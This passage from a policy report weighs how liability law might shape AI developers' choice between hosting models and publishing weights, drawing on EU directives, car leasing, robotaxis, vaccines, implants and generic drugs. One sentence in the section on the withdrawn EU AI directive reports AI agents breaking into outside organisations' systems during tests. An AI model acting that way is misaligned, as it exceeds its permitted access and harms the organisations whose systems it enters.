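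The timing of a release can decide which law applies. A substantial update counts as a new product, so a hosted model launched before 9 December 2026 may come under the new directive if its developer substantially updates it after that date. Weights that a company published before then and has not changed since will probably stay under the 1985 directive, which was not written with software in mind.

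### Evidence and presumptions

If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including by compiling new documents. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A product could break such a rule by lacking a legally required means of logging its operation.

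When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court presumes the defect, or its link to the harm, once the claimant shows that it is likely. Someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works to qualify. The defendant can try to rebut any of the presumptions.

These rules will be most useful against developers that host their models. A developer that withholds its record of a teenager's conversations risks a presumption that its chatbot was defective. A developer that kept no record has nothing to disclose and may escape the presumption, unless another law required it to keep one. A company that published weights can disclose its training records and test results, but not what a user did with a private copy. The directive doesn't apply to volunteers, so it doesn't require them to disclose anything.

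The presumption for complex cases could help a family show why a known model gave fatal advice, but it does little to help trace harm to published weights.

### Lighter duties for open-source organisations

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of digital products, treats some open-source organisations less strictly than companies but more strictly than volunteers. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, explains that the Act largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity and sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for business use. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they can't fine it for breaking these rules.

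A foundation that looked after a popular open model might qualify as a steward, if the act covers model weights. A company that published its own model commercially would have the full duties of a manufacturer, most of which begin in December 2027. The act does not itself provide damages for victims, but if a company breaks one of the act's security requirements and someone suffers the kind of harm the requirement was meant to prevent, a court must presume under the product liability directive that the product was defective.

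California legislators chose a different test when they revised a law that requires operating systems to tell apps how old their users are. The revision exempts anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Slater approves, because volunteer projects often have no central accounts through which to check ages. The same test would be a poor basis for exempting AI developers from liability, because a large company could publish a dangerous model for commercial advantage and qualify just by choosing the right licence. The company would not qualify under the EU's test, though courts will have to decide what counts as commercial.

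### The withdrawn AI directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022, which could have helped companies such as the hospital as well as individuals. It would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to win. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had influenced what the system did. But the claimant would still have had to show that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the harm. The proposal would therefore not have helped a victim who couldn't identify the model.

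The Commission withdrew the directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The dispute resumed in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main AI regulation.

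Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, also considers the AI Act sufficient. But Axel Voss, a German centre-right MEP, has criticised the Act's enforcement and spoken of gaps in the law, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers and fine them. These powers may prevent some accidents, but the fines don't compensate people who are hurt.

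The product liability directive partly covers the testing that worries van Sparrentak. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and its first commercial use of the product in the EU can make the directive apply even if nobody else receives the product. The directive reaches further here than American products liability. But if an escaped agent broke into a European company's servers, the company could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can. It would have to prove fault under national law, without the help that the withdrawn proposal might have given.

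## What do cars and robotaxis show?

A finance company can lease a customer a car or lend them the money to buy it. For years, New York law made the company liable for the driver's accidents if it leased the car but not if it lent the money. Car leasing is probably the closest real test of whether liability can push a company from keeping a product to selling it. Makers of self-driving software face a similar choice between running the cars themselves and selling them, though it is harder to tell how much liability has influenced their decisions.

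### Why carmakers stopped leasing in New York

A finance company owns a car it leases out, whereas a customer who buys a car with a loan owns it. Either way, the company has no say in how the customer drives. But New York made a vehicle's owner, including a leasing company, pay without limit when a careless driver hurt somebody. In *Graham v Dunkley* (2008), a New York appeals court explained that the rule was meant to give the injured person "recourse to a financially responsible defendant".

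A case in Rhode Island, which had a similar law, shows what the finance companies feared. A driver whose lease JP Morgan had financed rear-ended another car and killed the parents of a baby. The driver's insurance paid $1.3 million. The baby's guardians sued the bank as the car's owner, and its insurer paid a $28 million jury award. The bank stopped leasing, according to WardsAuto.

In January 2003 GMAC, the finance arm of General Motors, warned dealers that it would stop buying leases in New York, Connecticut and Rhode Island unless those states changed their laws. In the meantime it raised its fee by $405 per lease. GMAC and Ford's finance arm also offered customers a "balloon" loan, which typically has low monthly payments and a large final payment. F&I and Showroom's *GMAC May End Leases In Three States Due to Vicarious Liability* (2003) described the loan as similar to a lease, except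 that the customer's name goes on the car's title.

GMAC, General Motors' finance arm, stopped leasing cars in New York that spring, and Ford followed in July. "We need to limit our exposure," a Ford executive said in F&I and Showroom's *Ford Will Stop Leasing Vehicles in New York* (2003). Leasing had accounted for about a quarter of Ford's car sales in the state, according to Insurance Journal (2003). Chrysler's finance arm stopped leasing there in May 2004. F&I and Showroom later reported that leasing across New York fell by 75% after General Motors pulled out.

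A trade group for leasing companies counted 2,564 New York lawsuits against its members between January 2000 and June 2003, claiming a total of more than $6.5 billion. That is about $2.6 million per suit, though claimants often ask for far more than they get. The group complained that a leasing company would have owed nothing for the same accident if it had sold the car on instalments (The Auto Channel's *Vicarious Liability Threatens New York Leasing* (2003)).

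Congress ended this liability with the Graves Amendment, which became law on 10 August 2005. It protects a business that rents or leases out vehicles from being held liable merely because it owns them, unless the business itself was negligent or committed a crime. Finance companies then resumed leasing in New York.

This is good evidence that liability tied to ownership can push companies towards sale. The companies that left gave liability as their reason, came back once the law no longer applied, and in the meantime offered a substitute that differed from a lease mainly in who held the title. Other companies stayed and charged higher fees. Still, most of the figures come from an industry that wanted the law repealed, and publicizing their departure was also a way for companies to lobby. The same caution applies to an estimate that New Yorkers had paid an extra $132 million, which came from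 carmakers' and dealers' groups that were also fighting for repeal (Insurance Journal, 2004). No econometric study seems to separate the law's effect from other changes in the leasing market.

The law's supporters had hoped for a different response. One witness told the Senate Commerce Committee that states had kept owner liability to give profitable companies a reason to care about safety. A rental company, for example, might turn away a customer with a bad driving record. An industry witness answered that companies were liable for accidents that happened "after we gave up control" and that no best practice could protect them (Senate Commerce Committee). A finance company that switched from leases to loans lost even the weak safety incentive the law had given it, and the injured person lost a defendant with the money to pay damages.

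A legislature could make the same mistake with AI. If it made developers liable for whatever customers do with a hosted model, because the developer owns the model and the machines, but exempted developers who publish their weights, it would encourage developers to publish. Making both kinds of developer liable would remove the exemption, but victims would still find it harder to trace harm to published weights. Traceability played no part in the leasing case. The law exempted lenders even though a crash victim could easily find the finance company whether it had leased the car or lent the money to buy it.

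The finance companies could also switch from leases to loans without losing much income, because they earned money from both. An AI developer that publishes its weights may give up most of what it earns from selling access. It is more like a car rental company, which can't switch to selling cars when its customers only need one for a weekend. Rental companies faced the same liability, and they fought it by lobbying the states one by one and then Congress.

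### Running the cars or selling them

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a fleet of taxis with no driver. It decides where they go, maintains them, and employs people who can advise a car remotely when it gets stuck. Tesla has mostly sold its technology to car owners. Its Autopilot system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. (Tesla also began a small robotaxi service of its own in Austin in 2025.)

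A robotaxi has no driver, so when it hits a pedestrian, the operator is the obvious defendant. A company that sells driver assistance can blame the driver. If that defence always worked, liability rules would give companies a strong reason to sell systems that need supervision rather than run ones that don't.

The defence failed, at least in part, in a case about a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

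The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and should have done more to check that they were paying attention. They also said the name "Autopilot" made the system sound more capable than it was. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

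Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled, and Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement (Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*). In February 2026 the judge refused to set the verdict aside, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla was expected to appeal (Insurance Journal, 2026).

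If $42.6 million was a third of the compensation, the total was about $129 million. A robotaxi operator found solely to blame for the same crash would have owed all of it. Sharing the blame with a driver therefore saved Tesla about $86 million, but the punitive damages cost it more than twice that. The jury had to consider how much Tesla knew of the danger and how badly it had behaved, and could award punitive damages for conduct so reckless that it showed conscious disregard for people's safety (Hanson Bridgett (2025)). Selling the car did not protect Tesla from blame for how it had designed and sold the car. Publishing a model might likewise not protect a developer that knows the model is dangerous, if the victims can find the developer.

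One verdict is weak evidence, and an appeals court could reduce or overturn it. Tesla could also afford it. The punitive award was about 0.02% of the company's value at the time, which was roughly a trillion dollars, so it might not have changed Tesla's plans even if Tesla had expected it.

Regulators were a bigger threat than juries to Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

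A lawsuit would probably not have stopped the fleet that quickly. California could do it because one company, Cruise, ran all the cars and needed permission to run them. Cruise also held the recordings, so the authorities depended on it for evidence. A developer that hosts its model is in much the same position, except that in most places it doesn't need a permit.

### Did liability create the robotaxi fleet?

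Technology explains the fleet model at least as well as liability does. A robotaxi may rely on detailed maps of the streets it uses, expensive sensors that need cleaning and adjusting, and staff who can help it remotely. A company can provide these more easily for a few thousand cars in a few cities than for cars that private owners could take anywhere. A taxi that works all day also earns back the cost of its sensors sooner than a car that is usually parked.

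Liability gives companies reasons both to sell fully self-driving cars and to run them as robotaxis. Selling a car doesn't reduce a company's liability much, because there is no driver to blame in either case. The seller would still be liable for a car that the owner might neglect or take out in a snowstorm, whereas an operator can keep its cars off the road. But an operator is also liable for poor maintenance and bad advice from its remote staff.

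The two explanations are hard to separate, because the controls that make a robotaxi work also prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits. Waymo only runs its cars in places where they drive well, and the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case complained that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot in a similar way. The history of robotaxis is therefore weak evidence that liability makes companies keep control of a technology. Leasing is much better evidence that liability can make companies give up control, because technology played no part there.

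### A fund that carmakers pay into

*Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) proposes a form of enterprise liability for self-driving cars that would apply whether the maker sold the cars or ran them itself. Carmakers would pay levies into a fund that would compensate passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and others for bodily injuries "arising out of the operation" of a self-driving car, even if nothing was wrong with the car.

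The fund would pay medical bills without limit, apart from small contributions by the patient. It would pay up to $1 million for lost wages, up to $500,000 for lasting pain and disability, and up to $1 million to the heirs of someone who died. Buyers could pay extra for higher limits. In exchange, injured people would lose the right to sue the manufacturer for compensation, though they could still seek punitive damages for outrageous conduct where state law allows them.

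The fund would not pay for property damage, or for an owner's injuries if he caused them by neglecting the car's maintenance or failing to install an update. It also would not pay if the owner had modified the car in a way that caused the accident. Someone injured because a hacker attacked a car's software could bring an ordinary lawsuit.

Abraham and Rabin propose that Congress start the scheme when about a quarter of registered vehicles can drive themselves without a human ready to take over. They considered letting carmakers join voluntarily before then, but worried that a company facing many lawsuits over a bad design would join to save money instead of fixing the design. A voluntary scheme for AI developers might attract companies for the same reason.

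Abraham and Rabin expect ordinary products liability to work badly for these cars. Suppose a car fails to detect a cyclist against a bright sky and hits him. In many states he would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have detected him. Experts would argue about software that the maker keeps retraining and may regard as a trade secret. Abraham and Rabin think this would be "needlessly contentious and costly", and that it would be simpler to treat the injury as a cost of running cars. The carmaker would add that cost to the price. It would also have more reason than under a negligence rule to look for ways to prevent accidents that nobody yet knows how to avoid.

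Ramakrishnan thinks these worries about negligence are probably overblown. When somebody sues over an ordinary car, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, its decision to sell the car and the model's fatality rate. They could do the same for a self-driving car without understanding its software. Courts already decide whether an employer was careless in hiring or supervising someone, and they don't need a neuroscientist to explain the employee's brain.

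The Key Largo case supports both sides. The jury didn't need to know how the software recognises an intersection to decide whether Tesla should have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash, and most injured people don't have a claim worth that much trouble. Abraham and Rabin cite a 1987 study by RAND, a research institute, which found that 45 cents of every dollar spent on car accident cases went to lawyers' fees. Ramakrishnan is probably right that courts could handle these cases, and Abraham and Rabin are probably right that a fund would pay more people sooner.

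Under the New York law, a company could avoid liability by changing who owned the car. Under this scheme it could not, because the manufacturer pays whoever owns the car. A rule that covers only some competing products can still push people towards the others. In the Cato Institute's *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents*, Kyle Logue proposes making automakers pay for accidents involving all cars, including those that people drive. Otherwise the price of a self-driving car would include the cost of its accidents, while the price of a more dangerous ordinary car would not. An AI law that covered hosted models but not published ones would have the same problem.

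The exclusion for modified cars would work badly if lawmakers copied it for AI. Few owners rewrite their car's software, so the exclusion affects few accident victims. But the criminal who attacked the hospital had retrained the model he downloaded, and others like him would do the same. A fund that excluded altered models would spare developers the cost of the harms that release makes more likely.

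In *Commuting to Mars*, Ryan Calo calls the proposal sensible for the way people use cars today, but warns that it could "unravel" if their relationship to vehicles changes. This objection applies more strongly to a detailed scheme for general-purpose AI, because its uses change much faster.

### The insurer pays first

Britain chose a less drastic reform. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the car's insurer must pay for the damage. The person who handed control to the car can claim too. The rule took effect in April 2021. Browne Jacobson's *Automated vehicle insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* explains that the victim of a crash may not know, or care, whether a person or a machine made the mistake. The insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible,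 for example by suing the manufacturer under product liability law.

The Act lets an insurer refuse to pay a policyholder who was hurt because he altered the car's software against the policy's terms, or failed to install an update he should have known was critical to safety. But the insurer must still pay a pedestrian hurt in the same accident. This seems a better model for altered AI systems than Abraham and Rabin's exclusion, because it still compensates a bystander when someone else has tampered with the product.

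The British scheme does more to compensate victims than to settle who should bear the cost in the end. A bad design will cost a carmaker money only if insurers can prove a claim against it, or if they charge so much to insure its cars that people stop buying them. Insurers are at least better placed than a single injured person to prove such a claim, because they see many accidents, employ experts, and may notice that one model keeps hitting cyclists.

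The scheme wouldn't cover the attack on the hospital. Cars on public roads have number plates, and the law requires somebody to insure them. A criminal running a downloaded model wouldn't take out insurance, and the hospital wouldn't know which insurer to ask.

### A car has one purpose and can't be copied

A carmaker knows that its customers will drive its product, so it can test the cars on roads, count the crashes and estimate what they will cost. The developer of a general-purpose model has to consider users as different as hackers, lonely teenagers and doctors with a difficult diagnosis. Ramakrishnan points out that this makes misuse harder to foresee than for a narrow system such as driving software. The worst harms could also be far larger than a car crash. These differences weaken the case for charging AI developers in advance for their typical accidents, because nobody has a good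 record of what is typical.

A carmaker also keeps more control after a sale than a developer does after releasing a model for download. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States by sending them a software update meant to make drivers pay more attention. The maker of a connected car may also receive data from it, and crash investigators can usually find the car. Selling a connected car is in some ways closer to hosting a model than to publishing its weights.

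A car's owner also can't make a thousand copies of it overnight and give them to strangers. The manufacturer has to build and sell each car, so it can pay a levy on each one and add it to the price. Abraham and Rabin rely on that price to keep the number of cars, and therefore the number of accidents, from growing too large. A developer that publishes weights for free has no price to raise and doesn't know how many copies exist.

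## What do vaccines, drugs and implants show?

Car finance companies could escape New York's liability by lending money instead of leasing cars. Vaccine makers and the chemical companies that supplied materials for medical implants had no such alternative. When lawsuits multiplied in the 1980s and 1990s, several stopped supplying these products, and Congress intervened. Prescription drug law also covers who is liable for copies, and how to let some people have a dangerous product without letting everyone have it.

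### Vaccine makers leave the market

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011) describes a rise in lawsuits over DTP, the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Families who blamed the vaccine for their children's disabilities filed nine suits against its makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

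Vaccine makers passed much of the cost of liability on to buyers. *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (Manning, 1994) compared the price of DTP with the price of a vaccine against diphtheria and tetanus alone. The pertussis component added almost nothing to production costs but attracted many lawsuits, so the price difference was a reasonable measure of the cost of liability. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) reports that Manning found liability made up as much as 90% of the price of DTP, enough to raise the price tenfold.

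Buyers did not get a safer vaccine for the money. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) note that the DTP vaccine stayed essentially the same while lawsuits rose from about two a year to 217. A version with fewer side effects replaced it in the 1990s, after Congress removed most of the liability.

Manning (1996), in *Is the Insurance Aspect of Producer Liability Valued by Consumers*, found that liability also reduced demand for childhood vaccines. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, cautions that a fall in demand doesn't prove that liability did harm, because a price that reflects a product's dangers ought to put some buyers off. The test is whether the extra cost made the product safer, and for this vaccine it apparently didn't.

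Liability alone may not have driven vaccine makers out of the market. Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, studied a century of withdrawals and found that makers were more likely to leave when they had more competitors. A vaccine is expensive to develop but each extra dose costs little, so competition can push the price down until all but one or two makers leave. Withdrawals became more likely after the mid-1960s, but stricter liability, government purchasing and tougher rules from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) all arrived at about the same time, and Danzon and Pereira can't separate their effects.

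This history is better evidence about whether a developer will offer a model at all than about whether it will host the model or release it. Vaccines, like freely released model weights, benefit many people who never pay the supplier. A supplier that has to pay for all the harm its product causes may therefore leave the market even when the public would be better off if it stayed.

### A fund in place of lawsuits

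In 1986 Congress set up a fund that compensates people for vaccine injuries without proof of fault. A tax on each dose pays for it. Parents claim against the government, not the manufacturer, and an official normally has to decide within 240 days. A table lists the injuries that each vaccine can cause and how soon they should appear. If a child's injury matches the table, the parents don't have to prove that the vaccine caused it, though the government can try to prove that it didn't. The fund covers medical care, lost earnings and pain, and pays $250,000 for a death. It also pays the lawyers' fees for a failed claim, unless the claim was frivolous.

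Parents can reject the result and sue, but on far fewer grounds. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures as a baby in 1992, within a day of a DTP dose. After an official denied their claim, her parents sued the maker, arguing that the vaccine was defectively designed. The Supreme Court held that the 1986 law rules out all such design claims. It reasoned that taxing the makers to pay for the fund while leaving them exposed to these suits "would hardly coax them back into the market".

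Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented and would have let courts ask whether a different design could have avoided the side effect without compromising the vaccine's cost or usefulness. The majority replied that no judge would know how much extra cost or lost effectiveness was too much.

Lawsuits fell quickly after the fund began. Families filed 255 complaints against DTP suppliers in 1986 and 50 in 1989, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet. Prices fell too. By 1990 Lederle's vaccine cost 13% less than in 1986, even including a $4.56 tax on each dose. Philipson and colleagues found no evidence that vaccines became less safe.

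The fund steadied supply but did not bring back many suppliers. The United States had 26 licensed vaccine makers in 1967 and 12 in 2002. By then, five of the eight recommended childhood vaccines came from a single company. This fits Danzon and Pereira's view that high fixed costs and competition would have left few makers anyway.

Parents claim against the government, so they don't need to know which company made the dose. Under an industry-wide fund, victims of AI likewise wouldn't need to identify the model. But parents can usually show from medical records that their child had the vaccine, and researchers know roughly which injuries to put in the table. The family of the hospital patient might struggle to show that the criminal had used AI at all.

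Lawmakers would also have to decide what should replace the design claims. The FDA approves every vaccine before sale, and the 1986 law makes federal agencies responsible for promoting safer ones. If an AI fund came with the same protection from lawsuits but no regulator, nobody outside the company would judge whether the model was safe.

### Why DuPont stopped supplying implant makers

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw-joint implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of a polymer made by the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break up inside patients, and in June 1990 Vitek filed for bankruptcy, so patients sued DuPont instead. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, report 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. DuPont, which had earned a few thousand dollars from the implants, won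 every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million.

DuPont had told implant makers that it did not make its materials for medical use, and had relied on the rule protecting makers of component parts. The rule protected DuPont in the end, but the company stopped selling materials for any permanent implant. So did Dow Chemical and Dow Corning. In a survey of suppliers, about 60% were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest wanted the implant maker to promise to cover their legal costs and prove it could afford to. Most suppliers had little reason to take the risk because implants brought in so little money compared with cars or textiles.

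Galasso and Luo used these events to study how liability for suppliers affects the companies that depend on them. They compared American patents on implants, such as pacemakers and artificial hips, with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because the scandals over those products could have discouraged inventors directly. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990. After that, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. Each narrow category of implant had about 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 Galasso and Luo would have expected.

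Galasso and Luo found no significant drop in implant operations, which suggests that patients had not lost confidence in implants. Patenting by American companies fell relative to patenting by foreign ones, which sold in the same market but could more easily buy materials outside the United States. This suggests that the problem was the supply of materials rather than implant makers' fear of being sued themselves. The chemical companies' own patenting on the polymers didn't fall, presumably because they had much bigger markets to invent for. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, a rough figure that does not fully count the injuries that may have been avoided because there were fewer new devices.

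DuPont is probably the closest parallel to a developer whose base model other companies build into their products. It paid no damages in the cases that went to trial. The formula for expected liability would have put its cost close to zero, but that leaves out legal fees, which were thousands of times what DuPont earned from the implants. A developer that earns nothing from a download could easily be in the same position.

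However, DuPont could stop selling to implant makers and keep selling to everyone else. A developer with a hosted service can do the same, such as by refusing to serve clinics while still serving programmers. A developer that has published its weights can't, because a licence that forbids medical use doesn't stop a clinic from downloading the model. A developer that is worried enough about one use therefore has to withhold the weights from everybody. Liability for other companies' products may favour hosting for this reason, at least when the dangerous use is a small part of the business and the victims can easily find the developer.

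### An exemption for suppliers who stay out of the way

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act to bring suppliers back. Under the Act, a company that supplies raw materials or components for implants isn't liable if it took no part in designing, testing or making the implants and its own material wasn't dangerous or defective. The supplier can also ask a court to dismiss the case early, which was important because ten years of litigation, rather than the verdicts, had hurt DuPont. In the Act's first 18 years, suppliers relied on it in five cases and won them all.

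Implant patenting caught up with patenting for other devices about four or five years after the Act. Galasso and Luo call this only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, because implant makers had meanwhile looked for other materials and offered suppliers better guarantees. Implant patenting never rose above its old level relative to other devices, so the missing inventions were probably lost rather than delayed.

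A similar exemption for base models could reward developers for releasing weights and discourage them from helping customers with safety. If a developer hosted a model and helped a clinic fine-tune it, test the result and watch for mistakes, a court could decide that the developer had taken part in designing the clinic's product and so didn't qualify for the exemption. A developer that published its weights and never heard from the clinic would qualify easily. Lawmakers could avoid this by saying that testing and monitoring don't count as taking part.

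### Who is liable for a copied drug?

When a drug's patents expire, other companies can sell generic copies. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), two women had developed a severe movement disorder after taking generic versions of a stomach drug for years. They argued that the makers should have given a stronger warning. The Supreme Court ruled against them because federal law required the generic's label to match the brand-name drug's, so the makers couldn't have strengthened the warning.

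*Mutual v. Bartlett* (2013) applied the same reasoning to claims about a drug's design. Karen Bartlett lost much of her skin and most of her sight after taking a generic painkiller, and a jury awarded her about $21 million. An appeals court upheld the award, reasoning that the company could have obeyed both state and federal law by not selling the drug. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a company doesn't have to stop selling a drug in order to obey both.

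A hobbyist who reposts a model's weights couldn't use this defence. No federal law requires the copy to match the original, so the hobbyist is free to add a warning, strengthen the safeguards or not repost the model.

Patients who can't sue the maker of a generic may try to sue the company that developed the drug, since it wrote the label that the generic copied. Most American courts don't allow this. In *Foster v. American Home Products* (1994), a federal appeals court held that a brand-name company was not responsible for a product it didn't make or sell. The brand-name company pays to develop the drug and earns nothing from its rivals' copies. In states that follow this rule, a patient harmed by a poorly labelled generic may have nobody to sue.

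California is one of the few exceptions. In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), a woman had taken generic terbutaline in 2007 to prevent a premature birth, and her twins later had developmental problems. Novartis had never made the pills she took, and it had sold its rights to the brand-name version in 2001, but California's highest court let the twins sue Novartis for negligence. The court reasoned that a brand-name company knows generic makers must copy its label and is best placed to improve the warning. It also held that selling the rights did not automatically free Novartis from responsibility for a bad label it had left behind. Massachusetts' highest court took a middle position in *Rafferty v. Merck* (2018), allowing such claims only if the brand-name company was at least reckless.

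Under the majority rule, a developer might argue that it didn't supply the criminal's copy if he downloaded it from somebody else's page. But the reasons for the rule apply poorly to published weights. Generic makers copy a drug whether or not its inventor consents, and they take the inventor's customers. A developer that publishes weights invites people to copy them, often because it hopes to gain from their popularity.

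The Californian reasoning fits somewhat better, because the developer decides what goes into the model and knows that others will copy it. But strengthening a brand-name drug's label leads to stronger labels on all the generics, whereas releasing a corrected model doesn't replace the copies people already have. *T.H. v. Novartis* therefore better supports holding developers responsible for what they knew when they published, and perhaps for warning users later, than making them pay for failing to fix every copy.

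### Drugs that only registered patients can get

Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960, mostly outside the United States. The FDA had refused to approve the drug. In 1998 the agency allowed it for a complication of leprosy, on condition that the maker, Celgene, restricted its distribution. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to register, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests.

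Isotretinoin, an acne drug first sold as Accutane, can cause birth defects. Its maker, Roche, started a voluntary programme to prevent pregnancies in 1988, but some women taking the drug still became pregnant. Since 2006 the FDA has required all makers, including makers of generics, to use a single register called iPLEDGE.

These registers are much like vetted access to an AI model, and they show that companies can supply a dangerous product to many people while controlling who gets it. But the FDA made them compulsory. Fear of lawsuits may also have contributed, since Roche and Celgene both had good reason to worry about claims over birth defects. It's hard to say how much, because both companies were also trying to satisfy the FDA.

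Liability had a clearer effect in 2009, when Roche stopped selling Accutane in the United States. Roche blamed competition from generics and the cost of defending lawsuits, many of which were about bowel disease rather than birth defects. Lawsuits therefore helped push out the original supplier, but generic makers kept selling the drug, isotretinoin, which was still regulated through the same register.

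A company may also like controlled access because it keeps out competitors. In 2014 Mylan, a generics company, sued Celgene, alleging that Celgene had used the safety restrictions on thalidomide as an excuse not to sell Mylan the samples it needed to develop a generic version. Celgene settled in 2019. An AI developer that refuses to release its weights for safety reasons could easily have commercial reasons too.

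Registers would probably work less well for weights than for pills. A patient who breaks the rules can give away a month's supply, but a single approved laboratory that leaks a model's weights could make them available to everyone. Giving vetted users access through a hosted service avoids this risk.

### Safer products or fewer of them?

The lawsuits over vaccines and implants drove suppliers away, but liability can also encourage companies to invent safer products. In a 1993 study, the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs also spent proportionately more on research. Liability makes safer designs more valuable, but it also makes new products more expensive to sell. Beyond some point the added expense outweighs this benefit, and further liability reduces innovation by making new products unprofitable. Geistfeld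 reports that ten groups of industries were at or near that point in the mid-1980s.

The comparison doesn't prove that liability caused the research. Viscusi and Moore also found that companies with new products pay more for liability insurance, so the research could be raising their premiums. A survey of 101 senior executives gives more direct evidence, though it relies on their own accounts. Over half said that liability had led their companies to add safety features, and about 20% said that it had led them to decide against launching new products (Geistfeld).

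An earlier study by Galasso and Luo found that patenting of medical devices fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. A doctor who might be sued will pay more for a safer device. *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (2023) gives examples of such devices, including syringes with needles that retract after use. The equivalent for published weights might be safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Liability would encourage developers to work on these safeguards only if victims could trace harm from altered copies to the original developer.

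In a more recent study of leading device makers, Luo and Galasso found that after a lawsuit, both the defendant and other companies in the same product category launched fewer new products but didn't file fewer patents. If AI developers reacted the same way, liability would delay public access to models more than it slowed their development.

It's harder to show that liability reduces accidents. Polinsky and Shavell reviewed studies of small aircraft, cars and vaccines and concluded that liability's effect on safety had been small at most. The aviation industry's product liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, yet the rate of fatal accidents in small planes didn't fall any faster. One study found that liability had made flying more dangerous, because it discouraged people from replacing old planes. Similarly, if liability stopped developers from publishing new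 models with better safeguards, people could keep using the ones they had already downloaded.

Geistfeld considers accident figures too crude to settle the question. Polinsky and Shavell also give reasons to expect more from liability in other industries. People who buy small planes care a lot about avoiding crashes, so manufacturers have a strong reason to make them safe even without lawsuits. But when a criminal uses an AI model to harm a hospital, the hospital hasn't chosen the model and the criminal has no reason to choose a safer one.

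The biggest difference between AI and medicine is that a drug company has to get approval before it sells a drug. It usually tests the drug on a few dozen healthy volunteers, then on a hundred or so patients, and then on more than a thousand. Philipson and colleagues argue that when a regulator already checks a product's safety, extra liability may do little except raise the price. They limit this claim to cases where liability and regulation cover the same risks. Most AI models don't go through such approval, so liability could do more for their safety than it did for vaccines.

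It could also reduce supply more. When the FDA approved Vitek's jaw implant in 1983, it did not require stringent proof that such implants were safe. Galasso and Luo expect suppliers to be more likely to withdraw where regulation is light or the technology is new, and they name AI as a field where this could happen.

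## What if the developer cannot pay or cannot be reached?

Patients sued DuPont over their jaw implants because the maker, Vitek, was bankrupt. Lawyers and economists call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it owes. An AI developer could be judgment-proof because its model does more damage than the company is worth, or because its owners have arranged for it to own very little. It could also have plenty of money in a country where the victims can't collect it.

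### Damage that exceeds a company's assets

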